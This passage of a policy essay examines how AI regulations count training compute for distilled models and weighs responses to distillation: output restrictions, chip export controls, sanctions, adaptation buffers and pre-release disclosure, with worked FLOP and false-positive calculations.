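- A developer that distils a teacher model doesn't have to count the computation used to train the teacher.

Some accounts get the last rule wrong. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the developer of a distilled model must include the original model's computation, but the Commission's annex says the opposite. The confusion may come from another passage, in which the Commission treats a developer's later work on its own model, including distillation, as part of that model's lifecycle. That passage might extend a large model's obligations to a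 smaller version from the same company, but it doesn't apply to a student model that another company trains.

The difference can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The developer then uses a teacher model with 200 billion parameters to generate 200 billion tokens of answers, and fine-tunes the smaller model on the best tenth.

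| Activity | Calculation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) | 8 × 10²² | Yes, if they are private |
| Fine-tuning on the best tenth | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) | 8.4 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Training the teacher on 40 trillion tokens | 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

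The student's total is about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be 5.4 × 10²⁵, more than five times the threshold. Generating the answers adds only about 1%, even though the developer discarded 90% of them.

Synthetic data adds more to the total when a large model rewrites much of the pretraining text. If the same teacher had rewritten 5 trillion of the student's 15 trillion tokens, reading and rewriting the pages would have added 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and pushed the total just over 10²⁵. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter would have added less than a hundredth as much. The developer could get back under the threshold by publishing the rewrites. This would let researchers inspect the data, but it would also give every other developer free training material that doesn't count towards their totals.

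A developer that buys answers through an API usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher model has, so it can only guess how much computation the answers took. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%.

Erben and colleagues would not count any of the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble suggests otherwise. They argue that such data is more like an ordinary dataset than a part of training, since a developer can store it and use it for other models. They would count the computation used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model being trained, such as rollouts. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the search that generated this kind of data took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, while training on each move took about 10¹¹, so a regulator that counted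 only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation.

### Small changes to existing models

Many developers fine-tune someone else's model instead of pretraining their own. The European Commission generally makes them responsible for the result only if their changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If they can't determine or estimate that figure, the cut-off for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers takes about a fortieth of that amount.

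DLA Piper points out that fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities substantially with far less than a third of the original computation. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this one-third cut-off and describes it as mainly "forward-looking". A lower cut-off would cover many universities and start-ups that make harmless changes.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This is probably the EU's best tool for dealing with distilled models, but someone first has to notice how capable the model is. To catch false declarations, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the computation their developers declare. This would also pick out distilled models whose developers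 had declared everything correctly.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Saying where the data came from

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission released a template for this summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, and developers must use it to disclose the sources of their synthetic data. This requirement covers many more models than the systemic-risk rules do, because the usual threshold is only 10²³ FLOP and open-weight developers are not exempt.

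An honest summary would help outsiders trace a fault from a teacher model to its students, or notice that many models learned from the same source. Summaries are less likely to expose a developer that broke another company's terms, because that developer has a reason to leave the teacher out. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably audit a dataset for synthetic text, let alone identify which model wrote it. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model and stays below the one-third cut-off doesn't have to publish a summary.

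### The clause New York dropped

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of those. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

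The original clause was also limited, because the law's main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It would have covered the small models that large companies distil from their own large ones, and perhaps some of the richer Chinese developers. It would not have covered a start-up that spent $2 million distilling a leading model.

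Under New York's amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The student model in the EU example was trained with about a sixteenth of the threshold computation, so the law would not cover it even if it matched its teacher on every test. According to Cooley, the New York law also lacks the EU's power to designate a model for its capabilities.

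The amendment simplified compliance, because New York's definition now closely matches California's. It also weakened the law in other ways. Hochul and the legislature removed the original Act's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its requirement for a yearly independent audit. Even if they had kept the distillation clause, a covered developer would now mainly have to publish its safety plans and report incidents.

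### Restricting access to outputs

Anthropic wants to stop rivals from collecting its models' answers. The best argument for this is that it targets the copying without taking chips or models away from anyone else. Stopping them could matter most for skills such as hacking, where even a short delay gives defenders time to fix software.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three measures against distillation in September 2026. The first is to detect it, for instance by looking for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. The second is to share information among model developers, cloud companies and API resellers, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless on each. The third is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data.

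Anthropic uses software to recognise suspicious traffic and is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. But when it bans accounts, other accounts replace them within hours. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with ordinary ones.

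Anthropic had clearly not shut the distillers out by September 2026, when it reported more than ten times as many exchanges as it had in February. Better detection may explain much of the increase. Altering answers may not work for long either. The agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked.

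Altering answers could also harm honest users. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The company would then alter the answers sent to 18,000 distillers and about 49,900 honest users, so nearly three quarters of those affected would be honest. These users could complain if their accounts were blocked, but they may never notice that their answers are subtly worse. If one of them is a researcher who publishes the answers as a dataset, the faults will spread to models trained on it.

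A company could reduce this risk by altering only the parts of a response that help train a student model, such as the reasoning, and leaving the final answer correct. It could also wait until it is more certain that a user is distilling before it alters anything, but it would then miss more distillers.

### Restricting chips

Lambert considers controls on model outputs nearly unworkable. A developer can collect answers through resellers, buy them from someone else or learn from an open-weight model that was trained on a closed model's answers. This makes chips a better target for a government that wants to slow Chinese developers. A developer still needs a large cluster for pretraining and its own rollouts, and a cluster is much harder to hide than a set of answers.

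The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power, compared with 14% for China, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. But Chinese developers have smuggled chips, rented others through foreign cloud companies and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented computing power of this kind.

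If Moonshot is right, chips matter a great deal even to a company that American agencies accuse of relying on distillation. If Moonshot were the only company releasing strong open-weight models, and each were three months behind the frontier at release, the lag would grow to nine months before the next one if releases were six months apart, and to fifteen if they were twelve months apart.

Other developers would fill some of the gap, though those that rent foreign chips would also slow down. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, which a licensing rule may not cause. In early December, the rule was about two weeks old, too recent to have affected any model's release date.

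The record of restrictions on individual companies is mixed. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which makes it hard for American firms to sell technology to the companies on it. Zhipu had still released GLM-5.3 by 2026, and Barry ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking. Just Security cites evidence that Chinese technology companies have avoided such listings by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks. The US had a rule that would automatically extend listings to subsidiaries, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

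### Penalties and retaliation

Some people want to punish distillation as well as prevent it. Just Security argues that a developer caught distilling currently loses a few accounts but keeps what it has learned, so it has good reason to try again. It proposes that the US first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then prohibit American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training, and finally freeze their assets if they continue. At each stage, the US would say what a company had to do to have the measures lifted.

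Existing criminal law fits the problem less well. It is unclear whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets, and American prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress make it a crime to distil a model deliberately in breach of its terms. Legislation on that scale was likely to take time, according to Just Security. On 3 December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls on chips as part of its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Those controls would make distillation less useful to a developer without making it illegal.

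Sanctions could hurt American companies too. Cursor and Thinking Machines built on Moonshot's models, and freezing Moonshot's assets might make it legally risky for others to do the same. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. This is a more serious threat than any action against American AI companies, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths and those companies sell little in China. China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures in September, when it rejected the agencies' accusations.

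Stricter identity checks hinder research on closed models, and other rules burden academic and open developers, though some include exemptions. The AI Act exempts open-weight developers from writing most of the technical documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk. New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they are doing academic research. The trade restrictions proposed in Just Security would exempt discussions of AI safety so that American and Chinese researchers could still work together on shared dangers.

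### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argues against trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. As it becomes cheaper to match a capability, a government would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, until it was monitoring ordinary businesses and individuals. Toner wants governments to use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to make society harder to attack. Heim and Pilz's "critical period" is much the same idea.

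This approach doesn't depend on identifying distillers or catching smugglers, and it protects against models that nobody distilled. But the buffer may be too short, since open-weight models trail by only about three months overall and six to seven in hacking. A software company can fix many faults in that time if it knows about them, but hospitals and small businesses often take longer to install the fixes. Building better defences against new diseases can take years.

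Restrictions on outputs and chips can therefore be useful even if they eventually fail, because each month of delay leaves more time to build defences before a capability spreads. A government that spent a year blocking distillers but built no defences would have gained little once the capability spread.

### Disclosing models before release

Defenders can use the buffer only if they know it has begun. If a company uses a dangerous model internally for six months before releasing it, and a follower matches it three months after release, outsiders who first hear of the model on release day have only three of those nine months to prepare.

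Ord wants governments to require companies to disclose what their best internal models can do and their immediate plans for more capable ones. Without this disclosure, officials can't tell whether progress is speeding up, people have little reason to support rules for models they have never seen, and a model's release comes as a bigger shock.

In February 2025, Ord wrote that the EU required oversight only once a company deployed its model. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, go somewhat further. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it sells in the EU. It isn't clear whether that includes a model that only writes training data for its successor.

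California already requires large developers to send regulators a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York will do so from January. This is close to what Ord asked for, but the summaries go to officials, not the public. They also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could use a highly capable distilled model internally without reporting anything.

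Disclosure can also help followers by showing them which methods work. A company can limit this by describing what its model can do but not how it was trained. Defenders mostly need to know what the model can do, since a software company can prepare for a new kind of attack without knowing how to build the attacker's model.
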